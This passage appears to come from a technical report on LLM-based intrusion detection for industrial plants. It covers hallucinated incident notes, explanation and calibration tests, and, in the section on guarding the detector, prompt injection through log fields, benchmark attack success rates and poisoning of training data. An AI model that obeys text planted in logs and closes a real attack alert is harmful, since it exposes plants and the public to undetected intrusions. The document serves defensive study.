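In a plant, a false alarm can also lead somebody to stop equipment that was working properly. Customers may lose power or water, and an abrupt stop can damage machinery or create a hazard of its own. Suppose that a needless shutdown costs C and that stopping in time during a real attack prevents a loss of L. Shutting down at every alarm pays only if

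L ÷ C > (1 − precision) ÷ precision

At a precision of 10%, the loss prevented by a justified shutdown has to be about nine times the cost of a needless one. At 4% it has to be 24 times the cost, and at 0.7% about 140 times. Even a favourable ratio would not make the policy workable, because the detector in the third example would stop the plant more than 100 times a day.

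## Checking the model's evidence, explanations and confidence

Someone with a long queue of alarms will often judge each one by the model's note about it. Researchers call almost any error in such a note a hallucination. The word covers at least four different faults, and a check that exposes one can miss the rest.

### One incident note with four faults

Suppose a substation's records contain these entries:

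| Source | Entry |
|---|---|
| Engineering workstation, 02:06 | Login to account "protection-engineer", password correct |
| Relay 7, 02:10 | Overcurrent setting: old value 400 A, new value 600 A |
| Maintenance calendar | Relay 7, settings review, this week |

The higher setting makes the relay less sensitive, so a larger fault current can flow before it opens the breaker. An LLM reads the entries, labels the alert harmless and writes this invented note:

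> The control room approved the change at 02:04. An engineer then lowered relay 7's setting from 600 to 400 amperes. The password was correct, so this was an authorised engineer. The alert is harmless because the calendar lists a settings review for relay 7 this week.

| Statement | Fault | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The control room approved the change | The model invented a log entry | Software searches the log and finds no such entry |
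| The engineer lowered the setting | The model misread a real entry | Software compares the values in the note with those in the log |
| The correct password proves that this was an authorised engineer | The evidence does not support the conclusion | An analyst asks what else could explain the entry, such as a stolen password |
| The calendar makes the alert harmless | The stated reason did not drive the verdict | The team deletes the calendar entry, runs the model again and gets the same verdict |

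The fault in the last row is the hardest to notice, because the calendar entry is real and the note describes it correctly. If the verdict changes when the team gives the account a neutral name, then the name "protection-engineer" had made the model more likely to judge the activity harmless, and the note left this out.

*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of LLM agents in industrial workflows, uses a second LLM to read each transcript and label factual, referential and logical hallucinations. A second LLM can look for invented entries, misreadings and bad inferences, but only rerunning the original model can show what drove its verdict.

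### How often models invent evidence

Published hallucination rates range from 0.1% to more than 70%, mostly because researchers count different things. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites the lowest figure, which comes from a test on 1,000 alerts of a system that attaches citations to its reports. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports hallucinations in 66.4% of one model's runs on security exercises and 75.7% of another's, but its definition includes misleading and unjustified statements as well as false ones. It also found at least one hallucination in 47.8% of successful runs, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model's explanation is sound.

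The most informative measurement with current models uses published reports on attacks rather than logs. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had models read 315 such reports and list the attacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved in each incident. The models found most of the right items but also listed many wrong ones. Only 5.7% of the vulnerability identifiers that OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol listed matched the answer key.

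Very few of the wrong items were inventions. In a sample from two cheaper models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, Qian reports that 1.2% of items were unsupported and 65.6% were "background mentions", which are real items from the report that have nothing to do with the incident, such as a vulnerability from an older attack. Those percentages are shares of all items, including correct ones. Among the errors alone, background mentions make up about 75% and inventions about 1.4%. Most of the remaining errors were relevant items missing from the answer key, so the scores somewhat understate how well the models did. Two other LLMs, rather than people, sorted the sample.

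Jajodia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the causes of failed investigations. Fabrication was among the three main causes only for two of the Llama models and o3-mini. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed mainly because of wrong commands or an earlier wrong answer.

If newer models behave this way on a plant's logs, it will be more useful to check that each cited entry concerns the right device, hour and incident than to check only that the entry exists, which will catch few of their errors.

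### Testing whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

Kong and colleagues, who had GPT-4o label Modbus messages from six fields, also tested its explanations. In a second call, GPT-4o receives the message and the fixed label, copies out the fields that support the label, and proposes one change that should reverse it. The explanation is therefore a reconstruction after the event, which makes testing it all the more important. Kong and colleagues ran the classifier again on altered messages, with these results:

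| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the quoted fields appear in the message? | Always |
| Keep only the quoted fields | 95.64% of verdicts stayed the same, with no loss of confidence |
| Remove the quoted fields from a "critical" message | 95.27% of verdicts flipped to "normal" |
| Remove the quoted fields from a "normal" message | 44.19% of verdicts flipped to "critical" |
| Make the single change that GPT-4o proposed | 23.43% of verdicts flipped |

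The perfect score for quotation shows that the quoted fields were not invented, but a program could copy fields just as reliably. The removal test is more informative because it shows that when GPT-4o raises an alarm, its verdict usually depends on the fields it quotes. Those fields may still be poor reasons for an alarm. All of GPT-4o's errors on the LeMay dataset were false alarms, and a false alarm can pass the removal test as easily as a correct one.

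For "all clear" verdicts, by contrast, GPT-4o kept the label "normal" in about 56% of cases after the supposed reasons for it were gone. Perhaps the remaining fields also looked harmless, or perhaps GPT-4o treats "normal" as the default when nothing stands out. Either way, the quoted fields do not show that it looked for signs of an attack and ruled them out. A note that closes an alert should therefore list what the model searched for, where it searched and which records were missing, especially since triage agents tend to treat a search that finds nothing as evidence that the activity is harmless.

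Even the 44.19% may be too high. A message with missing fields is unlike anything GPT-4o would receive in service, and the model is prompted to treat malformed function codes as critical, so the missing fields themselves may have caused some of the flips. Kong and colleagues could have measured this effect by removing the same number of unquoted fields, but they report no such control.

The test also probably included no attacks that GPT-4o had wrongly labelled "normal". Kong and colleagues report that 73.15% of all verdicts flipped, which implies that about 57% of the messages were labelled "critical". That is close to the share in the LeMay dataset, where GPT-4o missed no attacks. If the messages came from that dataset, every "normal" verdict in the test was correct, and nobody yet knows what reasons GPT-4o gives when it labels a real attack "normal".

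The proposed changes did worst. For example, the error reply from the earlier section had function code 129 and error code 2. Changing the function code to 003, an ordinary read, leaves the error code in place, so the message may well still be critical. Engineers should not use such proposals to decide which alarms to suppress.

Other models have had the same difficulty. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested seven models on six datasets and found them far from perfect at editing an input so that their own answer would change. The result depended heavily on whether the original answer was still in the conversation. For this reason, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests each edit in a fresh conversation. Kong and colleagues' classifier received only the altered message, which avoids this bias. An edit that rewrites half the message could change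 the verdict without explaining much, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how small the edit is and whether it affects the words people consider relevant.

### Attention maps as explanations

Saber and colleagues explain their relay model's verdicts with a plot of the measured currents, shaded by the model's attention scores. In their one published example, which shows an attack, the shading is darkest between 33 and 38 milliseconds. They argue that the plot lets engineers validate the decision.

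Researchers have disputed such claims since at least 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention with other measures of which inputs matter and found that they often disagreed. It also found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the word. The alternative patterns also did badly on one of their tests, so they concluded that the earlier paper had not shown attention to be useless.

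The dispute remains unsettled for models like DistilBERT. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that it mostly concerned simpler networks with a single attention mechanism. DistilBERT has 72 across its six layers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theory supporting either side.

A utility can test the map directly. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a study of legal texts, removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks whether the prediction changes. For the relay, an engineer could replace the readings between 33 and 38 milliseconds with ordinary ones, then do the same for another stretch of equal length. If only the first replacement changes the verdict, the map has identified something the model relies on. Saber and colleagues report no such test.

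Even if an attention map passed, the engineer could not learn from it why the model output "attack". Saber and colleagues write that attention is high just after both attacks and real faults begin, so the map may show only when the currents changed.

### Confidence scores and repeated answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that nine in ten of its verdicts at 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bands by confidence and calculate

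ECE = sum over all bands of (share of verdicts in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 80 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 60 right, and gives 20 at 60% confidence and gets 12 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in the first band and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) applied this measure to threat reports. On the same family of reports, Qian found ECEs of 0.53 to 0.94 for current models. The two cheaper models stated an average confidence of at least 80%, but only 5% to 32% of their items were right. The strict answer key explains some of this gap, but the stated confidence was still far too high after Qian relabelled a sample more generously. GPT-6.1-Sol was no better calibrated than the cheaper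 models.

An analyst also cannot count on a model to give up when it cannot find the answer. In Jajodia and colleagues' investigations, GPT-5 gave confident but wrong answers to 14.9% of the questions and gave up on only 0.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shares were 11.5% and 1.6%.

A model that is well calibrated in a test may not stay so in real use, because the probability that a reported attack is real depends on how common attacks are. Suppose half the items in a test are attacks, and the model is right nine times out of ten when it reports an attack with 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one item in 1,000 on the real network is an attack, and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 9 to 999. A report made with 90% confidence then has about a 0.9% chance of being right.

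A simple alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Qian asked five times for each passage, which cut the calibration error for vulnerabilities from 0.84–0.94 to 0.16–0.21. Among the 30% of attacker groups that DeepSeek repeated most consistently, half were right, compared with 32% overall, so an analyst with little time could start with those.

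Agreement between runs shows that the model is consistent but not that it is right, because it could misread the relay setting the same way every time. When Qian added one false sentence to a report, the two cheaper models usually adopted it, and their confidence stayed high by both measures.

An agent's results are also harder to repeat exactly than a classifier's. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task with the randomness setting at zero. The scores still varied, more so for GPT-4o on the harder tasks, because the models did not always choose the same commands and one wrong command could derail the rest. Changes in wording can also affect results. When Saber and colleagues shortened the text around the same current readings, the share of attacks that DistilBERT missed almost doubled, from 2.4% to 4.5%, although they describe this as robust.

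### Retrieval, quotation and a second model

The most common remedy is retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to work from. In Qian's tests, retrieval combined with step-by-step reasoning raised the F1 for attacker groups by up to 0.133 but made practically no difference for vulnerabilities. More documents can also do harm. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) had LLMs write intrusion detection rules from descriptions of software flaws. The models invented very little until the researchers added sample code for each flaw, after which non-existent addresses and unrelated vulnerability numbers became much more common. The models may have copied addresses from the samples into the rules.

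The source of the documents and who selects them matter more. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system that the equipment maker GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants to help operators trace control logic. In an early version, a model reconstructed the logic from PDF printouts, and in a later one, an LLM agent planned its own searches. The installed version imports the control system's authoritative export into a database, which fixed software searches. The LLM interprets requests that the software cannot classify and explains the results. The paper reports experience with an assistant and does not test an attack detector, but evidence from working plants is rare.

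**Quotation.** Requiring a model to quote its evidence works well when the input has six fields. It is less reliable on long reports, where the passages Qian's models cited contained the claimed evidence in at most about half of cases, and usually far fewer. Often the model had used the standard name for an attack technique that the report described in other words, so requiring an exact match also rejects some sound evidence. It is reasonable to require an exact match for times, device names and settings, and software should do the matching.

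*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) combines several remedies for unsupported claims in incident reports. Software puts the detector's findings into fixed fields, and the model is prompted to use only those fields. A checker then compares each claim with the fields and triggers a rewrite if fewer than 80% match. On simulated attacks, the share of unsupported claims fell from 32% to 8%. Without the checker it fell to 14%, so most of the improvement came from the fields and the prompt.

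The model, LLaMA-2-13B, dates from 2023. The checker enforces the same measure that the researchers use to score the result, which inflates the system's score. It can also pass a report in which one claim in five has no support. More fundamentally, it compares the report with the detector's findings rather than with what happened, so a report that repeats the detector's mistake still counts as "faithful".

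A fill-in template produced slightly fewer invented events than Phan and colleagues' system (5.2% against 6.1%) but often left out important evidence. A plant could combine the two by having software fill in the times, devices and values and having the LLM write only the interpretation.

**A second check by a model.** Asking a model to review its own work can make the work worse, as the alert triage tests showed, and Qian's results suggest one reason. When DeepSeek judged whether items belonged to the incident, it accepted 93.3% of the correct items and 92.5% of the background mentions, so its review barely helped to tell them apart. GLM accepted 87.1% and 50.1% respectively, a large enough difference to help with ranking. An operator can test a proposed checker with little effort by giving it a set of relevant and irrelevant entries before relying on it. Using a different model doesn't guarantee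 a better check, since an outside checker in Qian's study helped only when its criteria for relevance matched the task.

Fixed rules are a useful addition where physics or the protocol gives a clear answer. Kampourakis and colleagues found no invented attack tactics in their system's output after a filter removed physically implausible reports. This result is for the filter and the LLM together, on the four scenarios for which the researchers had tuned the system.

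### Judging incident reports with analysts' checklists

A report can be accurate in every line and still fail to justify its conclusion. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for this problem, based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, many of whom work with factories or buildings. The checks include whether the report compares the traffic with normal behaviour and explains why maintenance would cause the alert.

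In their system, one LLM call scores the report against the checklist. Another breaks each item into specific points to look for, such as whether the time of the traffic matches the maintenance notice. A final call combines the two. With GPT-4.1, the scores correlated at 0.64 with those of experienced practitioners. A single plain call reached 0.63, so the extra calls hardly improved the ranking. They helped mainly by making the scores less lenient, and the typical error fell from 1.27 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale.

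Okada and colleagues also planted defects in 44 good reports, for instance by deleting the reasoning but keeping the conclusion. Their system clearly identified 29 of the defects, partly identified nine and missed six. The plain call clearly identified 16. The system costs about four cents and takes about three minutes per report, which makes it a practical way to find thin reasoning.

It does not protect against a wrong dismissal, though. All 40 real reports in the study concluded that the alert was harmless, and the planted defects did not change that conclusion. The judge also reads the report without the logs. The substation note above might well have scored higher if it had explained its invented approval and reversed setting in more detail.

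An LLM's opinion of the judge cannot safely replace an analyst's either. Three practitioners rated the plain call's comments as more accurate than the elaborate system's, 4.0 to 3.67 out of five, while an LLM rating the comments preferred the elaborate system's. Three people are too few to settle which assessment was right. Before using such a judge, a utility should have both the judge and analysts with access to the logs mark the same reports on staged attacks, including some that wrongly dismiss the alert.

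## Guarding the detector against manipulation

The errors described so far were accidental, but an intruder may also try to cause errors deliberately. A detector that reads logs is unusually exposed because intruders write part of what it reads. File names, web requests and many other log fields can hold text that an outsider chose. When software copies such a field into an LLM's input, the outsider's text appears alongside the operator's instructions. The model may then treat that text as an instruction too, which is called prompt injection.

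An outsider can also influence a detector earlier, through the data used to teach it what is normal, or through the company and tools that supply it. Each route needs its own defences.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares the problem to an old weakness of the telephone network. The network once carried control commands on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller who made the right sounds could imitate a command. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel.

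Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web page ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent remedy. An LLM predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, label outside text as data, or scan it for suspicious passages. These methods make injection less likely, but David C thinks it may never be fully preventable. He advises designers to limit what a misled model can do, and to consider not using an LLM where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

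Compact classifiers such as DistilBERT largely avoid prompt injection because they do not follow written instructions, but an intruder can still mislead them by changing the input in other ways. Atif and Ali tested such changes by altering traffic, so RoBERTa's good result in their test is not evidence about prompt injection.

### Resistance figures for current models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

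Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes. In each of the benchmark's 37 scenarios, an LLM agent working on a task comes across hidden text meant to make it do harm, such as leaking or destroying data. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked against several models. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

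| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | not stated | not stated | 9.2% |
| Most other leading models | not stated | not stated | 24–53% |

Fable 5.1 did best when it used tools, the setting closest to an alert triage agent's work, where no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. Anthropic has since replaced it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and newer models are probably at least as good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Cheap models also need to resist injection, because a centre with thousands of alerts a day may not want to pay for the best model. Pogorelec (2026),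 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress on this with Claude Haiku 5.5.

A fixed set of attacks soon becomes dated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the benchmark. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but even if those scenarios were a random sample, it would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

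How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the software around the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in a browser without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. A utility that connects its own log software directly to a model should check which of these safeguards it gets.

None of these tests used a detector. They counted harmful actions, but a detector can do serious harm just by labelling an attack "harmless". One safeguard Anthropic describes inspects incoming text for injected instructions, which could help a detector. Another blocks dangerous actions, but it would not catch a wrong verdict. A utility therefore has to work with specialists to measure for itself, on a test system, how often planted text changes a verdict.

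### Why a low failure rate is weak protection against repeated attempts

Repeated attempts follow the same formula as false alarms in a group of events. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In a harder test in the September card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With Anthropic's safeguards on, 0.39% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. The formula then gives a chance of 1 − 0.9961²⁰⁰, or about 54%, that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds, so the model would fail in over half of the scenarios despite resisting more than 99% of attempts.

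The last column of the table applies the formula to four models, all with safeguards and with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success, of 40 | Number the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

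The formula predicts too many failures because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios fail repeatedly and others withstand all 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows the same pattern for an older model, whose failure rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Even so, failures in 11 of 40 scenarios are much worse than 0.39% suggests. An operator also cannot tell from the average whether its own set-up resembles the scenarios that failed or those that held.

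Fable 5.1 was the best Claude model on the fixed benchmark but did much worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 here, so one test is a poor basis for choosing a model.

Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who had trained on the same scenarios. A real intruder usually does not know the set-up, and every attempt may give the intruder away. The second point can be put into numbers. Suppose staff notice each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the intruder out. The chance that the intruder succeeds first is

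q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × d)

With q at 0.39%, an attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed is about 28% if staff notice one failed attempt in 100, and under 4% if they notice one in ten. If staff never notice, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

If a scanner finds text in a log field that seems to be addressed to a language model, it should raise an alarm and not just delete the text. Apart from security tests, there are few innocent reasons for such text to be in a control network's logs. A scanner will still miss some attempts. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

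### Contaminated examples of normal behaviour

An anomaly detector trained on a plant's records of normal behaviour may learn to accept an attack if an intruder was already active when the plant made the records, or if someone altered them later. This can also happen by accident, for example when an engineer exports the wrong week of data.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect in August 2026 with 11 detectors, none of them an LLM, on the water-treatment testbed SWaT. They contaminated the "normal" training data using three methods, each at four levels from 1% to 10%. Two methods added readings from real attacks, and the third added random noise to normal readings. The table shows six of the detectors, and its F1 scores after contamination are calculated from the published losses.

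| Detector | What it checks | F1, clean data | F1, worst contamination | Attacks missed, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well it can rebuild 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Simple autoencoder | How well it can rebuild one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.87 | 0.20 | 20% |
| KNN | Distance to nearby training readings | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
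| PCA | Whether the sensors keep their usual relationships | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Isolation Forest | How easily random splits separate the reading from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

The 11 detectors' largest losses in F1 ranged from zero for Isolation Forest to 0.674 for ABOD. The LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, lost half its F1 score when the added attack readings made up only 1% of the training data, or about 100 minutes of a week-long recording. Random noise had little effect, though the researchers tried only one strength.

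Isolation Forest was stable, but it missed 42% of the attacks even with clean training data. Ozbek and colleagues prefer PCA and a support vector machine, whose scores started higher and fell only slightly.

The test probably exaggerates the damage to detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours. For most of the detectors, including KNN and ABOD, the researchers split the readings at random, so the added attack readings came from the same staged attacks as the test readings, sometimes only seconds apart. This fairly models an intruder who was present during the recording and carries on in the same way, but it does not show that the detector would also miss a different attack. The test was lenient in another respect, because the researchers reset every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks, which few plants have.

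These numbers do not apply to LLMs, but LLMs also depend on clean records. A prompted LLM learns from local examples if its prompt includes samples of normal traffic or it can look up how analysts closed earlier alerts. If a triage agent wrongly closes an alert and the software stores the case as an example of harmless activity, the agent will have a precedent for closing the next similar alert. A person should therefore approve each example before it is stored, and the plant should keep dated copies of old baselines. After every update, staff can rerun the detector on a fixed set of staged attacks and compare the results with those of the previous version. This will reveal a general loss of detection, but it may miss contamination that affects only an attack outside the set.

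### The supplier and the tools

A utility that rents a model also depends on whoever can change it. An honest supplier may accidentally alter the detector's behaviour with an update, and an intruder who breaks into the supplier could alter it deliberately. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to demand a list of the software components, including where the models run, and to require the vendor by contract to report signs of improper advice. Operators should also keep control over turning AI features on and off.

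The model that answers a request may not be the one the plant selected. When Anthropic's filters for cyber security and biology block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. In Gray Swan's benchmark, this happened in 23% of runs overall and in roughly half of the coding runs. It did not weaken resistance to injection: attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that the older model handled and 0.07% of the others. But intrusion logs contain a lot of material that might trigger such a filter, and the older model may be better or worse at detecting attacks. A plant that has tested one model should therefore record which model produced each verdict.

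The tools an agent calls also bring in outside text. A service that looks up suspicious addresses, for example, returns descriptions that third parties wrote. The software should treat these descriptions as untrusted input, even when the service is reputable.

### The risk that remains after each defence

A detector is harder to manipulate when it reads coded fields instead of free text. Kong and colleagues' six Modbus fields contain only codes and numbers, so an outsider can't write a sentence in them. Logs need more processing. Software can replace each file name with a neutral label and add facts it has computed, such as whether the file is new on that machine. This removes most opportunities for injection, but also some evidence, since a strange name or an unusual command may reveal an intruder. The coded values can also be false, as with a forged tank level.

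Where the model does need free text, it matters who could have written it. David C recommends a rule from a public discussion between developers: an LLM should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. For a detector, this means that text an intruder could have written may justify escalating an alert but never closing one. This includes maintenance tickets if anyone with an office password can create them.

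A misled agent with read-only access cannot change a relay setting or delete a log. If data also leaves the control network over a one-way link, the agent has no path back to the equipment. It can still give a wrong verdict, and any lookup it makes in an outside service sends some information out of the company.

Ordinary software can compare the model's citations with the records, and no text in a log can make it skip that check. However, it cannot detect whether the model left out a more important record. A second LLM could, but if it reads the same text as the first, the same injection may mislead both. Giving the second model only the coded fields is safer.

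The most valuable defence is probably to prevent the LLM from silencing alarms. The plant's written rules and conventional detectors send their alarms directly to staff, and the LLM can add comments or further alarms but cannot remove any. Even if a prompt injection succeeds completely, the plant loses only what the LLM would have contributed. However, this defence gives up the main saving from triage, which comes from closing alerts. A workable compromise is to protect a short list of alarms, such as the one for a controller program that changes without a work order, and let the model close others.

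Staff can recheck a random sample of the alerts the detector closes. Repeated attempts then help the defender, because each wrongly closed alert is another chance to notice the attack. If staff recheck 5% of closed alerts, they have a 5% chance of seeing an attack that set off one wrongly closed alert, but a 64% chance of seeing at least one alert from an attack that set off 20. An intruder who causes only one or two alerts will probably escape the sample.

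**Logging inputs and outputs.** David C suggests logging all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right and failed calls may reveal the early ones. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the logs should identify the AI system separately from people and other machines. The logs should be kept where the model cannot write to them. Logging doesn't prevent a wrong verdict, but it lets staff who have found one injection search for the same text elsewhere, remove it and rerun every alert that contained it. If they use another LLM for that search, it will also be exposed to the intruder's text.

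## Deciding what the model may decide and where it runs

No defence can fully prevent a model from reaching a wrong verdict, so the harm a model can do depends largely on what its owner allows it to do. The table lists six possible roles, from least to most authority.

| Role | Worst credible error | Evidence needed first | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an alert | A convincing but false reason persuades an analyst to close a real attack | Accurate notes on staged attacks, checked against the records | Staff read the alert and the records themselves |
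| Rank alerts | A real attack sinks so low that nobody reaches it | The positions of staged attacks in the queue, compared with a simple ranking | The simple ranking |
| Dismiss alerts | Nobody ever looks at a real attack | The miss rate on dozens of staged attacks, including new kinds | Every alert returns to the staff |
| Raise its own alerts | A flood of false alarms hides a real one | The false alarm rate over months of the plant's own data | Staff switch off the model's alerts and keep the other detectors |
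| Block traffic | A genuine trip command never reaches its breaker | Testbed trials in every operating state, including real faults, with the longest delay measured | The block expires by itself, and fixed firewall rules stay in force |
| Stop or allow a physical action | Someone dies, or equipment is destroyed | The same certification as any other safety system | Relays and safety systems that the model cannot override |

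Giving a model more authority generally increases the risk, but not steadily. When a model raises its own alerts, its errors are visible because staff have to deal with every false alarm, whereas a wrong dismissal stays hidden. A plant could reasonably let a model raise a limited number of alerts a day before letting it dismiss any.

A model's role can also grow without anyone deciding it should. If a model ranks 200 alerts and the staff have time for 40, it has in effect dismissed the other 160. The plant then needs the same evidence it would need before letting a model dismiss alerts, or at least someone to read a random sample of those 160.

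### The joint guidance of December 2025

The fullest official advice on these choices is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary. Five of the six companies thanked by name in it sell network security products, but the text does not read like marketing. It tells operators to consider first whether an established tool already meets their needs.

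The agencies' firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because a model can hallucinate and give operators false information. They place LLMs mainly on business networks and make four requests that matter for a detector.

The plant should push data outward to the AI system, preferably over a one-way link, so that the AI system has no standing connection into the control network. Triage agents can then search only the data the plant sends. Because they tend to treat an empty search as evidence that nothing malicious happened, the software has to show the model which records the plant does not export.

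People should take part in critical decisions. Where AI directly influences control, the agencies want predefined points at which a person has to intervene, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them.

Operators should know the system's error rates, including how its false positives compare with the base rate of real events. The agencies set no limits, so each operator has to work out how many alarms its staff can handle.

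Finally, operators should set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems. A plant can only return to its older system if it keeps that system running and its staff still know how to use it.

The guidance covers AI in general, and its worked example is about predicting generator failures. An operator has to translate it for intrusion detection.

### When threat detection becomes a safety decision

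The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, so their warning does not rule out using LLMs to find intruders. They list anomaly and threat detection, using combined plant and office data, among the uses of AI on business networks. Those uses even include "autonomous defense" of both plant and office systems. The agencies do not explain how far this defense may go, but elsewhere they advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop.

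Whether a model is detecting a threat or making a safety decision depends on what its output is connected to. Suppose a model concludes that a relay's current measurements are false. It is detecting a threat if that conclusion appears on an analyst's screen, but with the same accuracy it is making a safety decision if the conclusion can block the relay's trip command, as Saber and colleagues proposed.

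Putting a person between the model and the equipment does not always change this. An operator who has 30 seconds to act and no information except the model's note will probably do what the note recommends. Operators need enough time and some independent evidence, such as a reading from a second instrument or a phone call to the substation.

### The case for a faster automatic response

People are slow to respond, and attackers may be getting faster. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) quotes a security consultant who puts the effort of studying an unfamiliar industrial system at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM", which is a vendor's figure of speech rather than a measurement. Alspach also relays Dragos's account of an intruder who broke into the office network of Monterrey's water utility in January 2026 and used Claude to find an industrial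 gateway. If attackers save hours with these tools, defenders who wait for a meeting may act too late.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) make a more careful version of the argument in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory. They point out that doing without AI has its own risks, because overworked operators misread complex situations and manual analysis can take too long in an emergency. Utilities already accept some automatic action. According to the paper, Entergy Louisiana's system, which uses smart meter data to reroute power and isolate problems, has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

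The need for speed is a weaker argument for letting an LLM decide than for automation in general. An LLM is too slow to do a protection relay's job, and when an attack unfolds over hours, a person has time to decide. An LLM's speed matters mainly when the right response is due within seconds or minutes, and even then the LLM doesn't need to be free to choose the response. Engineers can write a rule beforehand, such as "end all remote sessions if three substations receive unscheduled open commands", and conventional software can carry it out faster and more predictably than an LLM.

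Stewart and colleagues' ratings, which are their own judgements, also support using AI to notice problems more than using it to act on them. For autonomous grid control, they put the consequences of AI failure in their highest class and the consequences of doing without AI at "moderate". For fault detection, they rate the consequences of doing without AI as "high".

Automatic response also makes the detector itself a target. If the detector can open a breaker, an intruder can get the breaker opened by misleading the detector, without having access to the breaker.

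Stopping is not always the safe choice either. Stewart and colleagues mention that Californian utilities cut power in dry, windy weather because an outage is better than a wildfire. For a hospital or a waterworks, losing power may be the greater danger. Engineers have to set these priorities in advance for each site.

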